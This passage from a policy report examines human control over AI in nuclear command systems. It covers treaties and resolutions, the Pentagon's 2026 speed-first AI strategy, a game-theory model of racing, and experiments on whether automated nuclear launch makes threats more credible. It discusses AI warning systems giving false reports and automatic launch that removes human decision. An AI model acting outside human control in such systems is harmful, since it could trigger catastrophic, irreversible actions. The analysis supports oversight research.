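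| Measure | What it covers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| US-China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China |
| French and British policy | All actions critical to "informing and executing" sovereign decisions | France and Britain |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | 118 states in favour, 9 against, 44 abstentions |
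| UN talks on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Regulations to be developed by 2028 | A compromise among the states taking part |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | Advanced AI in general | Britain's proposal, not yet agreed |

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the first two commitments and urges other nuclear-armed states to publish their own. The French and British wording is broader than the American and Chinese wording because "informing" a decision could include analyzing a warning. But it doesn't specify how much a person has to check, so an officer who approves a machine's assessment after 20 seconds might count as being in control.

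Resolution 80/23 goes further by demanding human control and oversight over the whole command system, and it expresses concern that AI could shorten the time for decisions and produce misleading information. But General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, according to the United Nations record: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained. Three of the four governments whose promises the paper quotes voted against the resolution, so a government can accept human control over a launch and still refuse outside rules for its warning systems.

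Most uses of AI in nuclear forces come well before a launch decision. CSIS's *Left of Launch* lists security, intelligence and warning, modelling, and maintenance. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the current head of US Strategic Command describing AI as "now integral" to its mission, where it helps analyse vast streams of data. A leader could keep full control of the launch decision, as the US-China statement requires, and still base it on a false report. The false report about the Chinese ship would not have violated the statement either, since nobody was considering a nuclear launch.

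Other measures could cover this earlier analysis. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that committee versions of the American defence bill for fiscal 2026 called for AI governance frameworks and teams to oversee and assess models. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a way to assess the risks of AI throughout nuclear command systems, including early warning. These measures are harder to explain to the public than a promise that no computer will launch a nuclear weapon, but they apply to the stage where an error like the one in 2026 begins.

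International talks have produced little that binds the main military powers. The November talks on autonomous weapons did not settle whether future rules would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. On 4 December the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over these weapons, but Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that the nuclear powers did not attend the conference.

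Britain hopes to agree the Manchester Compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), calls for people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, for developers to report risks and incidents, and for independent experts to check their work. These principles would suit military analysis software, but the announcement does not mention military or nuclear systems. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

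### The pressure to move faster

The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 instead favors speed. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, declared that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system does what people intend. The strategy calls for the newest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law.

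The strategy is mainly about adopting AI quickly and does not order commanders to fire sooner. But one of its projects would use AI agents for decisions from campaign planning to carrying out strikes, and another would give leading models to three million military and civilian staff. A reasonable argument for frequent updates is that an old model may make mistakes a new one would avoid.

Thirty days can also be enough for some useful testing. To show with 95% confidence that a model makes a serious error in fewer than one report in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 reports without a serious error. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 500 hours, or about a month's work for three analysts. It would take longer to learn how deception affects the model, or whether users stop checking its reports. If commanders treat this testing as an obstacle, they will find these weaknesses only when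 the system is in use.

Fear of being slower can make a government speed up even if it would prefer both sides to slow down. Suppose each government values the outcomes at 3 if both are slow, 2 if it alone is fast, 1 if both are fast, and 0 if it alone is slow. If *q* is the chance that the rival stays slow, being slow is worth 3q and being fast is worth 2q + (1 − q). Staying slow is therefore better only if *q* is above 50%.

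Survivable forces reduce how much a government must trust its rival before staying slow makes sense. If they raise the value of being the only slow side from 0 to 0.8, staying slow is the better choice whenever the chance that the rival will also stay slow is above about 17%. But if being the only fast side is worth 4, perhaps because it could bring a quick victory, each government does better by speeding up however much it trusts the other. A promise to slow down would then need some way to detect and punish cheating.

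A government may also want to frighten its opponent by handing control to a machine. A human leader who threatens nuclear war might back down, but automatic launch removes that option. Schelling compared this kind of commitment to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three experiments in Britain to test whether automation makes nuclear threats more convincing.

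Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin first warned NATO vaguely against using missiles or strike aircraft. Participants then read a version in which he explicitly threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon, either by his own decision or through an AI system that would launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detected NATO's action.

Among 800 members of the public, people rated nuclear use 12 percentage points more likely under the automated threat than under the explicit threat that Putin would carry out himself. The automated threat also raised the share strongly opposed to defying him from 11% to 20%. A second experiment with about 1,060 people removed a sentence that stressed the computer's final control. The automated threat was still more credible, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically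 significant.

In the third experiment, 117 members of the British parliament responded differently. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% for both explicit threats, so automation did not make the threat noticeably more credible. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public.

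These results are some evidence that automation could help a government coerce others. But the advantage is inconsistent, and survey answers may not predict what politicians would do in a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems. In their scenario, a false alarm about NATO aircraft could lead directly to a nuclear launch. Members of the public thought an accidental launch was over 13 points more likely with automation, while the politicians' estimates did not differ significantly.

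Participants also learned from the scenario that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its opponent of this, perhaps by revealing how the system worked, which could also help someone deceive the system.
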